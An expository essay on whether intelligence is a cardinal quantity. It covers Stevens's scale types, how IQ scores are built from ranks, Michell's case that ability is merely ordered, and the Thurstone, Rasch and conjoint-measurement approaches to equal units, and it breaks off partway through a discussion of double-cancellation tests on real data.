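# Intelligence as a cardinal quantity: can cognitive ability be measured on a scale that extends beyond humans?

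## What measuring intelligence in units would require

Intelligence is a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, according to the much-cited definition in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* by Deary, Cox and Hill (2021). People often speak of it as an amount. They say that a student is smarter than before, that one class gained as much from a training programme as another did, or that a physicist is twice as intelligent as the rest of us. If we could only rank minds by intelligence, the first claim would still make sense but the other two would not.

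Saying that someone is "smarter than before" requires only a ranking of the two states. Saying that one person "gained as much as" another requires comparing differences, and a ranking doesn't show whether the step from tenth place to ninth is as big as the step from second to first. Saying that one person is "twice as intelligent" as another requires a scale on which zero means no intelligence. An attribute is a cardinal quantity if its amounts can be compared by difference or by ratio, and not only by rank. Length is a cardinal quantity, but neither psychology nor the philosophy of measurement has settled whether intelligence is.

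### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for these distinctions comes from S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who studied hearing. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether it was possible to measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, mainly over what "measurement" meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much the numbers on a scale can be changed while still representing what was measured. The more changes a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry.

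An ordinal scale shows only which of two things has more of a quality. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Any change that keeps the order leaves the scale equally valid, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 4, 9 or 1, 50, 51. But such a change can alter which group has the higher average. If two pupils in one class score 2 and 8 on a test, and two in another score 5 and 6, the second class has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. Squaring every score keeps all four pupils in the same order but puts the first class ahead, 34 against 30.5. If the scores are only ordinal, neither result is the right one. Stevens accepted that, strictly speaking, psychologists should not compute means on such scales, but he did not want to outlaw a practice that often led to fruitful results.

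On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A room that warms from 10° to 20° and then to 30° has warmed by the same amount twice, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50°, 68° and 86°. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant is allowed, and it changes the unit and moves the zero. But 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

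A ratio scale has a true zero, and its units can be converted only by multiplying by a positive constant, as from metres to feet. A two-metre plank is therefore twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit. Temperature is also on a ratio scale when measured in kelvins, where 10 °C and 20 °C are about 283 K and 293 K, a difference of about 3.5%.

Narens (1981) states the scheme algebraically. If φ is one proper assignment of numbers, the others are rφ for a ratio scale and rφ + s for an interval scale, where r is any positive number and s is any number. For an ordinal scale, the others are the strictly increasing functions of φ.

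| Claim | What it compares | Weakest scale that will do | Changes that scale permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smarter than before" | Two amounts, by order | Ordinal | Any that keep the order |
| "Gained as much as" | Two differences | Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant |
| "Twice as intelligent" | Two amounts, as a multiple | Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant |

Some claims require less of a scale than they seem to. "She gained twice as much as he did" is a ratio of differences, so an interval scale is enough. The idea that a machine might exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees also compares differences. It requires equal units across the whole range from chimpanzee to machine, but not a zero point for intelligence.

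Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like grades of leather, but thought of them as attempts to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence. He wrote that human attributes of this sort usually exist in amounts that are large compared with the range of their variation, much like everyday temperatures. This is an odd remark about an attribute known only by rank, because it already compares amounts.

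### How ranks become an IQ

IQ was originally a quotient. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. Test publishers now report a deviation IQ instead, which shows where a person ranks among people of the same age on a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15.

To make one, the publisher gives the test to a large norm sample and records each person's raw score, such as the number of right answers. It ranks the raw scores within each age group and turns each rank into a percentile. It then finds where that percentile falls on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and labels the curve so that the middle is 100 and each standard deviation is 15 points. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* sets out these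 steps and notes that the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test for adults, uses the same protocol. In symbols, someone who does better than a proportion p of the age group gets

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal curve has the proportion p below it. A person who beats half the group gets 100, one who beats 84% gets 115, and one who beats 97.7% gets 130.

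IQs are calculated only from the ranks of raw scores, so squaring every raw score first would not change anyone's IQ. The test publisher chooses the bell-shaped distribution of IQs, which appears however the raw scores were distributed.

Pearson, which publishes the children's version of the Wechsler test, converts raw points on each subtest to a scale with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. In the tables for children who have just turned six in *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a scaled score of 20 on the block-pattern subtest covers three raw points, while a score of 26 covers one. A scaled score of 19 on vocabulary takes 31 or 32 raw points at that age and 45 or 46 at eleven. Because the number of raw points per scaled point varies, raw points and scaled points cannot both be equal units, and possibly neither is.

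Specialists disagree about whether the finished scores have equal intervals. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025), in *The GRoNC*, a set of reporting guidelines for test developers, treat such scores as ordinal unless someone can justify more, because transforming data cannot raise its level of measurement. They allow exceptions, for instance when the raw scores already had equal intervals and followed a bell curve. Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, writing as chief scientist of a company that sells an online IQ test, holds that IQs function as interval data, so that the ten points from 80 to 90 equal the ten from 110 to 120. The ranking procedure cannot establish this by itself, but it would be enough to add the premise that ability follows a bell curve in the population. The procedure would then recover the units of ability, whereas with any other distribution it would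 distort them.

### The general factor

An IQ adds up scores on quite different tasks, and the main reason for combining them is the general factor, or g. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and, as Deary and colleagues recount, found a general component in every one that accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports a figure of 38.9%, based on four tests and 76,783 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The remaining variance comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from the particular tests, and from error. General factors from different test batteries correlate highly, so people's ranking does not depend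 much on which battery is used.

Nobody knows what causes the correlations between test scores. Spearman attributed them to a general ability, but Godfrey Thomson showed how the same pattern could arise without one. Statisticians extract g from these correlations, which stay the same wherever a test has its zero and however large its points are, so g has no natural zero or unit. Because g reflects only differences between people, an ability that everyone had in equal measure would not show up in it.

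It also describes differences between people at one time. *Beyond Structure and Change* distinguishes it from the common factor in how people's abilities change over time. Comparing a person's intelligence with someone else's may therefore not measure quite the same thing as comparing it with their own at an earlier time.

### Twice 70, and the top of the ranking

Even Warne, who grants IQ equal units, denies that a person who scores 140 has twice the intelligence of one who scores 70. Zero on the scale does not mark the absence of intelligence, and the mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Other conventions give the same two people a different ratio. On T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, they get about 77 and 30, a ratio of more than two and a half. Raymond Cattell's Culture Fair test, with a standard deviation of 24, would give them 164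 and 52, a ratio of more than three. An IQ of 0 is only a rank, some 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, and in a normal distribution fewer than one person in 70 billion would score that low.

The highest IQ score is also a rank. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If one test ranked all these people in a single group, first place would be a one-in-8.2-billion position. On a normal curve, that is about 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an IQ just under 195 (100 + 15 × 6.33). Real IQs compare people of the same age, so the true limit is lower, at about 184 for an age group of 100 million. No living person's rank corresponds to a score of 200 or 250. A newcomer who beat the top scorer would take first place and receive the same score, whether the winning margin was one question or a hundred.

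Test publishers print scores beyond the ranks they have observed. Gary, Lenhard and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples*, put a typical norm sample at 100 people per year of age, and the top rank among 100 people corresponds to an IQ of about 138. Higher scores depend on statistical models that pool neighbouring ages and on the assumed normal curve. Full-scale IQ on the children's Wechsler test ordinarily stops at 160, but Raiford and colleagues extended the tables to 210 for highly gifted children. The extension has some practical use, since it gave 43% of the 108 gifted children they studied a higher full-scale score, but the highest of those scores was 162. They estimate that only one child in 20 million would reach 180. On the same curve, only one person in about nine trillion would reach 210, and nine trillion is roughly a thousand times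 the number of people alive.

### Three separate questions

People who argue over whether intelligence comes in units often conflate several questions. Michell (1997) distinguishes two of them in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*.

One question is whether intelligence itself has amounts. Michell argues that an attribute is a quantity only if it has a certain internal structure. For example, any two different magnitudes must differ by a third magnitude of the same kind, and the order in which magnitudes are added must not change the total. Anyone can check part of this structure for length by laying rods end to end. Temperatures can't be combined that way, but physicists have indirect evidence that temperature is a quantity. On Michell's account, the claim that intelligence is a quantity is an empirical hypothesis that could be false.

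Whether an attribute is a quantity is separate from whether a given procedure measures it correctly. Temperature was a quantity before there were thermometers, and it remains one even when a thermometer measures it badly. Water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to 4 °C, so a water thermometer would put temperatures in that range in the wrong order. Similarly, one can believe that intelligence is a quantity and still think that IQ tests stretch it at one end of the scale and compress it at the other. Stevens's definition makes this distinction easy to miss, because it counts any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement of some sort. Michell reserves the word "measurement" for estimating how many units of a real quantity something has.

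The scale must also keep its meaning above the best human. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer can't measure lower temperatures. Similarly, a test can't distinguish among those who answer every item correctly. IQ scores are also relative only to the human population, as The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who’s the smartest?* points out in proposing tests for any animal or machine. Even if the units between IQ 80 and IQ 120 are equal, they may not continue beyond the range where there are people to rank.

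Five main views compete to answer these questions:

- Intelligence can be ranked but not measured, since, as Michell objects, psychologists have not shown that it has the structure of a quantity.
- Test statistics already yield equal units, for instance through the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty.
- The units should come from physical quantities that already have them, such as the time a mind takes over a task or the capacity of a brain.
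- Mathematics can define intelligence for any possible mind, human or not, by how well that mind performs across a wide range of tasks.
- No single scale exists, because intelligence is a collection of abilities and each of two minds can be ahead in some of them.

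## The view that intelligence can be ranked but not measured

The case against measuring intelligence is older than intelligence tests. It began as an attack on Gustav Fechner, a German scientist trained in physics, who published a way to measure the strength of sensations in 1860. Fechner used the smallest difference a person can notice as his unit. He concluded that a sensation grows with the logarithm of its physical cause, so each doubling of a light's intensity makes it look brighter by the same amount.

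The French mathematician Jules Tannery objected in 1875 that sensations don't have amounts that can be added. A length grows only by more length, and a metre is the same whether we add it to ten others or to a hundred. But if you hold an object while it heats up, the warmth eventually turns into pain, and pain isn't just more warmth. Tannery thought the steps in between also differed in kind, though less so. The physiologist Johannes von Kries argued in 1882 that equating two increases in a sensation made no more sense than asking which length equals one second. He called the idea that one pain could be exactly ten times as strong as another "simply unfathomable", as quoted by the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*

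Tannery still accepted that people can rank sensations by strength. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon in 1905, took much the same view of his own test. He wrote that it did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid side by side as lengths can. They formed "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", though he added that for practical purposes the ranking was as good as a measure. Lewis Terman, who turned the scale into the American Stanford–Binet test, underlined the phrase about a hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" next to it, as Michell (2012) recounts in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*.

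### Michell's argument

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has made the fullest modern case that Binet was right. He starts from the premise that intelligence might not be a quantity, and adds that having an order doesn't show that it is one. Many psychologists have assumed that order is enough. Edward Thorndike wrote in 1918 that whatever exists, exists in some amount. Michell takes a counterexample from Kant: the series human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal. Each concept is more specific than the one after it. But nobody can say whether the step from primate to human adds more specificity than the step from mammal to primate, because what sets humans apart from other primates differs in kind from what sets primates apart from other mammals. So some series have an order but no amounts, and researchers have to find out whether intelligence is one of them.

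Michell's next premise is that nobody has tested whether intelligence is a quantity. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he distinguishes the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is a quantity, using a test that would come out differently if it weren't, from the instrumental task of devising a procedure to estimate how much of it someone has. He argues that psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, took up the second task without doing the first. He calls their discipline pathological, meaning that its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignore or disguise the omission. He partly blames Stevens's definition of measurement, which is so broad that it leaves nothing to test.

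These two premises show only that we don't know whether intelligence is a quantity. To conclude that it isn't, Michell needs a third premise, that the steps between degrees of ability differ in kind.

Three mental arithmetic problems illustrate this view. The first is 7 × 8. The second, 75 × 38, is harder because it needs the same multiplication tables and also enough memory to hold several interim results. The third is to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 75. The quick way is to notice that they average 38, so the sum is 75 × 38. This is harder than the second problem because it also takes an idea. Anyone who can solve the third problem this way can solve the other two, so the order is clear. Michell would say that the two increases in difficulty have no relative size, any more than the steps in Kant's series do.

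The example also suggests an objection to his view. Someone with a prodigious memory could do without the idea and add the 75 numbers one at a time. Where memory can replace insight, there may be a rate of exchange between the two, which would be a start on comparing the steps.

Michell's most detailed illustration is the independence of elderly people, which doctors grade by what they can still do, from climbing stairs and getting into a bath down to controlling their bowels. People tend to lose these capacities in a similar order. Someone who can do everything another person can, and one thing more, is more independent. But independence consists only of these separate capacities, and losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to dress, so the losses are not equal amounts of a single quantity.

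If the third premise holds, a better test would not make intelligence measurable. Even the worry that IQ points might be stretched at one end of the scale would be misplaced, because it assumes there are true distances between levels of intelligence for the test to distort. Michell sometimes concludes that mental abilities are merely ordered, and sometimes only that this is the most plausible reading for now. Larroulet Philippi thinks Michell probably intends the weaker claim.

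### Four versions of the quantity objection

The historian of psychology Edwin Boring named this criticism "the quantity objection" in 1921. Larroulet Philippi finds four arguments under that name and thinks none of them should make an optimist about measurement give up.

- Extensiveness: an attribute is a quantity only if a whole gets its amount from the amounts of its parts, as a wall gets its weight from its bricks. A loud tone doesn't contain several faint ones, so loudness would fail. But so would temperature and density, which everyone accepts as quantities. Half a cup of tea is as hot as the full cup.
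- Conceivability: we can't imagine degrees of the attribute adding up. Von Kries relied on this, but Fechner evidently could imagine it, and a report of what one person can't conceive gives nobody else a reason.
- Homogeneity: degrees of the attribute differ in kind, so increases in it are increases in different things. This is the most plausible version and the one Michell develops. Its weakness is that Tannery never explained how much sameness a quantity needs, even though he allowed that sameness comes in degrees.
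- Causal bases: different mechanisms produce different degrees of the attribute, as different nerves carry warmth and pain. But one animal may be fitter than another because of longer legs and a third because of sharper eyes, and it would be rash to rule out measuring fitness on that ground.

One of Larroulet Philippi's three replies to Michell's own version of this view is that a quantity needn't be a kind of stuff. Gravitational force isn't a kind of stuff, so the absence of a substance called independence proves little.

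A stronger objection to the idea that we can rank minds without measuring them arises if mathematical ability is simply the set of problems a person has the capacity to solve. A pupil who can solve fewer problems than a classmate can often solve one that the classmate can't. Neither set then contains the other, so on Michell's definition neither pupil has more ability, and they don't have the same amount either. On this account, ability can't be measured, and two people can be ranked only if one can do everything the other can. Michell had made a similar point in 2000, when he wrote that patterns of right and wrong answers put people only in a partial order.

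Larroulet Philippi's main reply is that psychometricians don't define ability as a collection of skills. Many of them suppose that it is a hidden cause of the answers people give. Heat melts wax, burns skin and makes mercury expand, but these different effects don't show that temperature comes in different kinds. Similarly, one quantity could cause success on problems that demand quite different skills.

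This reply works only if such a cause exists, which is still an open question for general intelligence. Michell also complains that psychologists define hidden causes only by their supposed effects, so that mathematical ability is whatever leads to mathematical performance. Larroulet Philippi largely agrees that researchers who suppose a quantity exists must also say what it would do and then check.

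His model for this is the study of earthquakes. Seismologists used to grade them by their effects, such as general panic, falling plaster or fissures in the ground, which differ in kind as much as test items do. In 1935 Charles Richter instead assumed that a single quantity determined the largest swing on a particular type of seismometer, once he had allowed for distance and other factors. This gave him testable predictions. Stations in different places should give the same earthquake the same magnitude, and the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should be the same at any distance. Later work exposed problems with Richter's scale and led to better ones.

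A few psychologists have worked in a similar way. The Lexile programme, which measures reading ability, calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. Researchers can then check whether they get the same estimate of a reader's ability from easy texts as from hard ones. Larroulet Philippi doesn't claim the programme has succeeded, and he thinks such work is rare.

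### The comparison with temperature

Optimists often appeal to the history of the thermometer. People could tell hot from cold long before they had a temperature scale, and early instruments called thermoscopes showed only which of two things was hotter. Turning that ranking into a measurement took centuries, and no single experiment settled the matter. Physicists had to shield their instruments from changes in air pressure, allow for differences between flasks, use theory to connect temperature to other quantities, and check whether the predictions were roughly right. Optimists conclude that psychology's current lack of equal units is little evidence about whether it will ever have them.

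Michell answers, in another paper that Larroulet Philippi quotes, that even though temperature turned out to be a quantity, it doesn't follow that everything with degrees is one. He is surely right. The history of science is also likely to mislead us on this point, because textbooks cover thermometers but mostly leave out failed attempts to measure something.

The precedent does weaken some of the arguments on his side, though. Medieval followers of Aristotle held that heat could not be a quantity, because two warm bodies in contact don't make a greater heat as two rods make a greater length. They were right that warm bodies don't combine this way, but temperature is a quantity all the same. Michell explains such cases by distinguishing the states of a substance from its temperature. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, but the differences in temperature between them are all of one kind.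 Physicists can draw this distinction with confidence because they have a theory of temperature. Psychologists have no comparable theory of intelligence, so it is hard to know whether the differences among test items belong to the ability or only to the tasks in which it appears.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, points out a possibility between ranking and full measurement: people may know something about the sizes of a scale's steps without knowing that they are equal. Suppose two pupils in one class both score 2, and two in another class score 1 and 9. Order alone can't show which class has the higher average. If we also know that no step is as much as three times the size of any other, the second class must have the higher average. Such partial knowledge could support many modest claims about intelligence. But if Michell is right, the steps have no sizes, so we can't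 have even partial knowledge of them.

### The dispute over item response models

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) gave the best-known defence of psychometrics against Michell in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accepted his criticism of classical test theory, the older approach to test scores, because it fits any data. But they rejected his criticism of item response theory, a family of models that calculate the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Researchers regularly reject these models when their predictions fail.

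A standard item response model assumes that ability is a quantity, that answers depend on that ability alone, and that the chance of success rises with ability along a particular curve. When the data don't fit the model, at least one assumption is wrong, but the data don't show which. Borsboom and Mellenbergh saw nothing pathological in this. Scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, a point philosophers call the Quine–Duhem thesis.

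They also argued that intelligence could be a quantity even if the answers to test items showed irregular patterns. For example, very bright people might suspect that a question has a subtler answer than the one the tester wants. The question might then be harder than a second one for those people, but easier than the second one for everyone else. Such a pair could fail the checks that Michell recommends even if intelligence is a quantity. These checks come from conjoint measurement, a theory of when orderings alone can establish equal units.

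Michell (2004) replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he had accused scientists, not models. He pointed out that Duhem allowed a scientist who is confident of the other assumptions to blame a failure on the remaining one. In the six textbooks Michell examined, the possible explanations for poor fit include a test that involves more than one ability and a curve of the wrong shape, but not an ability that isn't a quantity. Test developers also discard items that spoil the fit, so a good fit is partly a result of their choices. A good fit can also occur without a quantity. When Michell wrote a set of attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, people's responses matched a strict, error-free model almost perfectly, and he expected that a looser, probabilistic model would fit such data too.

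Michell argues that measurement in the Rasch model depends on people making mistakes. In this model, a person whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, and at two units above the chance is 88%. The distance between person and item is therefore inferred from how often the person gets such items wrong. If testers could remove every distraction, lapse and lucky guess, people would pass all the items up to their level and fail all those above it, so more precise testing would leave only a ranking. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze. If the planets disappear when the haze clears, the astronomer should conclude that they were never there.

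The comparison works only if slips are interference from outside the ability being tested, and they may not be. Part of being good at chess is finding the right move reliably, so a player's occasional blunders reflect their strength as much as their good moves do. If cognitive ability is like this, removing every slip would remove part of what the test was meant to measure.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that no direct test of the quantity hypothesis exists, and they don't say what result would lead a modeller to drop it rather than blame the curve or the items. Michell shows that equal units are unproved, but not that there are none. He says he would be persuaded by a theory that explains what makes one item require exactly twice as much ability as another. In 2008 he knew of no such theory, and he quoted the psychometrician Susan Embretson's admission that for attributes of this sort "there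 is no natural metric".

### What would follow for minds above ours

If Michell is right, a mind that could solve every problem a human can, and others that no human can, would still be smarter than we are. His argument does not limit how many such minds could be ranked one above another, or what the highest of them could do. But the question of how much smarter they were would have no answer, even with a better test. We could not say, for example, that such a mind was as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, because the two gaps would consist of different capacities and their sizes could not be compared.

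Even the word "smarter" would apply less often than people expect. A mind that proved theorems no mathematician could prove, but failed a puzzle most children can solve, would not rank above us, below us or equal to us. We could count the problems it solved and compare its total with ours, but the result would depend on which problems we included.

Michell also argues that if degrees of ability differ in kind, they probably obey different causal laws, so something that improves ability at one level need not improve it at another. A long record of gains below the human level would then be poor evidence of how hard the next gain would be. We could still describe a mind above ours by what it knows and which methods it can use. We could also time how long it takes to do a task, but on Michell's view this would not give us a unit of intelligence.

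## The view that test statistics already yield equal units

Many psychometricians think that test results already contain a unit of ability. A ranking uses only the order of people's scores, but a test also shows how often people at each level get each item right. These success rates may show how far apart the levels are. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built scales on this principle in the 1920s, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler version in 1960.

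### Thurstone's absolute scaling

Thurstone (1925), in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, used Binet test results from 3,000 London schoolchildren. He assumed that ability follows a normal curve within each age group, and placed each question at the point on the curve where the proportion of children above it equals the proportion who answered it correctly. For example, 39.1% of the seven-year-olds and 68.2% of the eight-year-olds answered question 40 correctly, so it belongs 0.28 standard deviations above the mean of the seven-year-olds and 0.47 standard deviations below the mean of the eight-year-olds.

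Both positions belong to the same question, so they must be the same point on a common scale:

M₇ + 0.28σ₇ = M₈ − 0.47σ₈

Here M is the mean ability of an age group and σ is its standard deviation. Given the younger group's M and σ, two questions are enough to find the older group's M and σ, though Thurstone used dozens. If two questions lie one standard deviation apart for the younger children but only half a standard deviation apart for the older ones, the older group's standard deviation is twice as large. Thurstone linked each age to the next this way from 3 to 14, using the youngest group's standard deviation as his unit.

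One check on the method is to plot the questions' positions in one group against their positions in the other. The plot should be a straight line if ability is normally distributed in both groups on the same scale. Thurstone found correlations above 0.97 for every pair of neighbouring ages. These correlations are weaker evidence of a straight line than they seem, because two sets of positions that rise together usually correlate highly even if the relationship is slightly curved.

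Thurstone (1927) gave better evidence two years later in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, which re-analysed a language test on which American pupils filled in missing words. An earlier researcher had assumed that every school grade had the same spread of ability, and under that assumption the sentences seemed to get harder as the pupils got older. One sentence had a difficulty of 2.79 in Grade II and 6.83 in Grade XII. When Thurstone let the spread vary, its difficulty stayed around 3.8 across grades, as it should if the scale is sound. By his estimate, the spread in Grade XII was more than twice that in Grade II.

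### A zero for intelligence

Thurstone's scale still had no true zero. In 1927 he explained that by "absolute" he meant that the scale did not depend on the units of the raw scores or the shape of their distribution, not "measurement from an absolute origin" (quoted in Bezruczko, 2000, *Thurstone, Measurement For a New Science*).

A year later Thurstone thought he had also found the origin. His paper *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928) drew on several tests in which the spread of ability rose with the average. He extended this trend back to the point where children would not vary at all and took the average ability at that point as zero. He could then use his growth curves to find the age at which intelligence begins.

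In the 1927 figures, with the spread in Grade II as the unit, the average in Grade VIII was 3.08 units higher than in Grade II and the spread was 1.33. A straight line through these two grades reaches a spread of zero about 9.4 units below the Grade II average. If that point is taken as zero ability, the average eighth-grader would have a third more language ability than the average second-grader. But a line through Grades VII and VIII alone is steeper and reaches zero only 2.2 units below the Grade II average, which would give the average eighth-grader 2.4 times as much ability. Two neighbouring grades are a poor basis for a line, but the example shows how far the zero can move if the trend isn't quite straight.

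The extrapolation assumes that ability is normally distributed at every age, that the units stay the same down to infancy, and that the trend continues below the youngest children tested. It also assumes that a group with no variation in intelligence has zero intelligence. A group with an average of zero would plausibly have no variation, since nobody can have less than zero, but a group with no variation could have an average above zero. For example, the number of fingers barely varies among babies, but the average is about ten.

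Infants don't follow the trend anyway. Bayley (1949), in *Consistency and Variability in the Growth of Intelligence*, tested children in Berkeley, California, from the first month of life to the age of 18. The standard deviation of their IQs, calculated as quotients, fell from 19.5 points at one month to 6.7 at twelve months and then rose again. Other infant tests also showed the least variation near the first birthday, including tests scored in raw points. Bayley suggested that simple coordination of the senses and muscles matures at about that age, so slow developers catch up before more complex abilities create new differences. If so, a line extended from school age back to infancy covers more than one ability.

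The German educational researcher Diether Hopf points out in *Entwicklung der Intelligenz und Reform des Bildungswesens* (1971) that the procedure Thurstone used for other tests would have put the zero of the Binet test several years before birth. Thurstone avoided this by changing the shape of the extrapolated curve for that test, and was openly uneasy about doing so. Hopf was writing against a popular claim by the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom that children have developed half of their adult intelligence by the age of four. Describing intelligence as half developed requires a true zero, and Bloom relied partly on scales from the 1920s to justify it. Thurstone's own curves for seven separate abilities put the halfway point at about 7 years for perceptual speed and 13 for word fluency.

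### The Rasch model

Rasch did not need to assume that ability follows a normal curve. His model describes what happens when one person attempts one item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

In the Rasch model, ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b, where P is the chance of a right answer, θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, and ln is the natural logarithm. Psychometricians call the unit of ability and difficulty a logit. When ability and difficulty are equal, the odds are 1 to 1 and the chance is 50%. One more logit of ability raises the odds to about 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance. Another 0.69 logits doubles the odds to 5.4 to 1, a chance of about 84%.

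A gain of 0.69 logits in ability doubles a person's odds of answering any item correctly. A 10% chance on a hard item (odds of 1 to 9) becomes about 18% (2 to 9), and a 90% chance on an easy item becomes about 95%.

We can also write the model without logarithms. If A = e^θ and D = e^b, then

odds of success = A / D

Doubling a person's ability, A, doubles their odds of success on every item, and an A of zero would mean no chance on any item. A therefore behaves like a ratio scale of odds. When two people attempt the same item, dividing one person's odds by the other's cancels the item's difficulty, D, and leaves the ratio of their abilities. This ratio doesn't depend on which item they attempted. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, as Perline, Wright and Wainer recount in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979).

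One person can therefore be twice as able as another in a sense, but the ratio depends on what counts as a success. Suppose one person solves half of a set of equally hard problems and another solves two-thirds, so their odds of success are 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. A tester now groups the problems in threes and awards a pass for each group with at least two right answers. If the attempts are independent, the first person still passes half the time, but the second passes 74% of the time. The ratio of their odds has risen from 2 to about 2.9, although neither person has changed.

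Other item response models let items differ in more than difficulty. Some add a parameter for how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and some add a floor for lucky guesses, such as 25% on a question with four options. These models can fit real tests better. But if items differ in steepness, one person's odds of success may be twice another's on one item and four times on the next, so no single ratio describes how their abilities compare.

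In 1993 a Rasch analyst tried to locate zero ability on the logit scale, which has no lowest point. The data came from 30,000 Chicago pupils whose reading and mathematics tests shared a scale from first to eighth grade. In a random sample of 248 pupils, growth slowed with age. Reading ability rose linearly with ln(age + 1) and mathematics ability with ln(age + 2), with age in years. The analyst took the point where each logarithm is zero as zero ability. This put zero reading ability at −15.3 logits, at birth, and zero mathematics ability at −22.6 logits, a year before birth, which the analyst identified with conception.

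These zeros depend on the unit of time, because a logarithm is zero when the number inside it is 1, which here means one year. Counting in months instead leaves the growth curves and their fit unchanged but moves the zeros to 11 months before birth for reading and 23 months before birth for mathematics.

### Conjoint measurement

Rasch's model assumes a particular curve relating ability to success. Conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, needs only the order of the success rates. Suppose weak pupils do as well on an easy item as average pupils do on a hard one, and average pupils do as well on the easy item as strong pupils do on the hard one. Switching from the hard item to the easy one then makes up for both the step from weak to average and the step from average to strong. If ability and the easiness of an item make separate contributions to success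 that add together, the two steps are equal.

Researchers can test whether the contributions could add up. The main test is called double cancellation, and it needs at least three groups of people and three items. The success rates in this table are invented:

| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Average group | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Strong group | 55% | 70% | 90% |

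The weak group does better on the medium item than the average group does on the hard one (30% against 25%). The average group does better on the easy item than the strong group does on the medium one (75% against 70%). If each success rate reflects a sum of ability and easiness, then

weak + medium > average + hard

average + easy > strong + medium

Adding the two lines and cancelling "average" and "medium", which appear on both sides, leaves

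weak + easy > strong + hard

So the weak group has to do better on the easy item than the strong group does on the hard one, and in the table it does, by 60% to 55%. If the 60% were 45%, stronger groups would still do better on every item and every group would still find the same items easier, but no rescaling of the percentages could turn them into sums.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the contributions are additive, because larger tables have to meet further conditions of the same type, with more terms to cancel. Karabatsos's *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* presents a method for testing them all together. If the data meet all these conditions and some technical ones, ability and difficulty both have interval scales with a common unit.

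### Tests on real data

Perline and colleagues applied double cancellation to two data sets. The first consisted of nine yes-or-no items from the records of 490 people released from prison in the United States. The parole board used these items to predict parole violations. The second was Rasch's own example, an intelligence subtest taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. The researchers grouped people by total score, calculated each group's success rate on each item or set of items, and examined every block of three rows and three columns. They looked mainly at the version of the test whose outcome isn't already guaranteed by the ordering of groups and items.

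The parole data failed the test in 24% of the 2,916 blocks where it applied, and the recruits' data failed in 11% of 5,586. In an earlier experiment on how loudness combines across the two ears, the failure rate was between 0.2% and 2.6%. Some failures must be due to chance, since only ten recruits were in the highest-scoring group, but the researchers had no way to calculate how many.

A computer search also looked for the rescaling of success rates that came closest to being additive. The resulting abilities correlated at 0.99 or higher with the Rasch abilities in both data sets, so logits were close to the best additive spacing. This agreement is little evidence of a quantity behind the recruits' scores, because it also held for the parole records, where the "items" were facts such as having finished school or having gone to prison for an offence that didn't involve car theft. By the usual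 overall measure, the parole data also fit the Rasch model well, even though six of the nine items changed in relative difficulty between low and high scorers.

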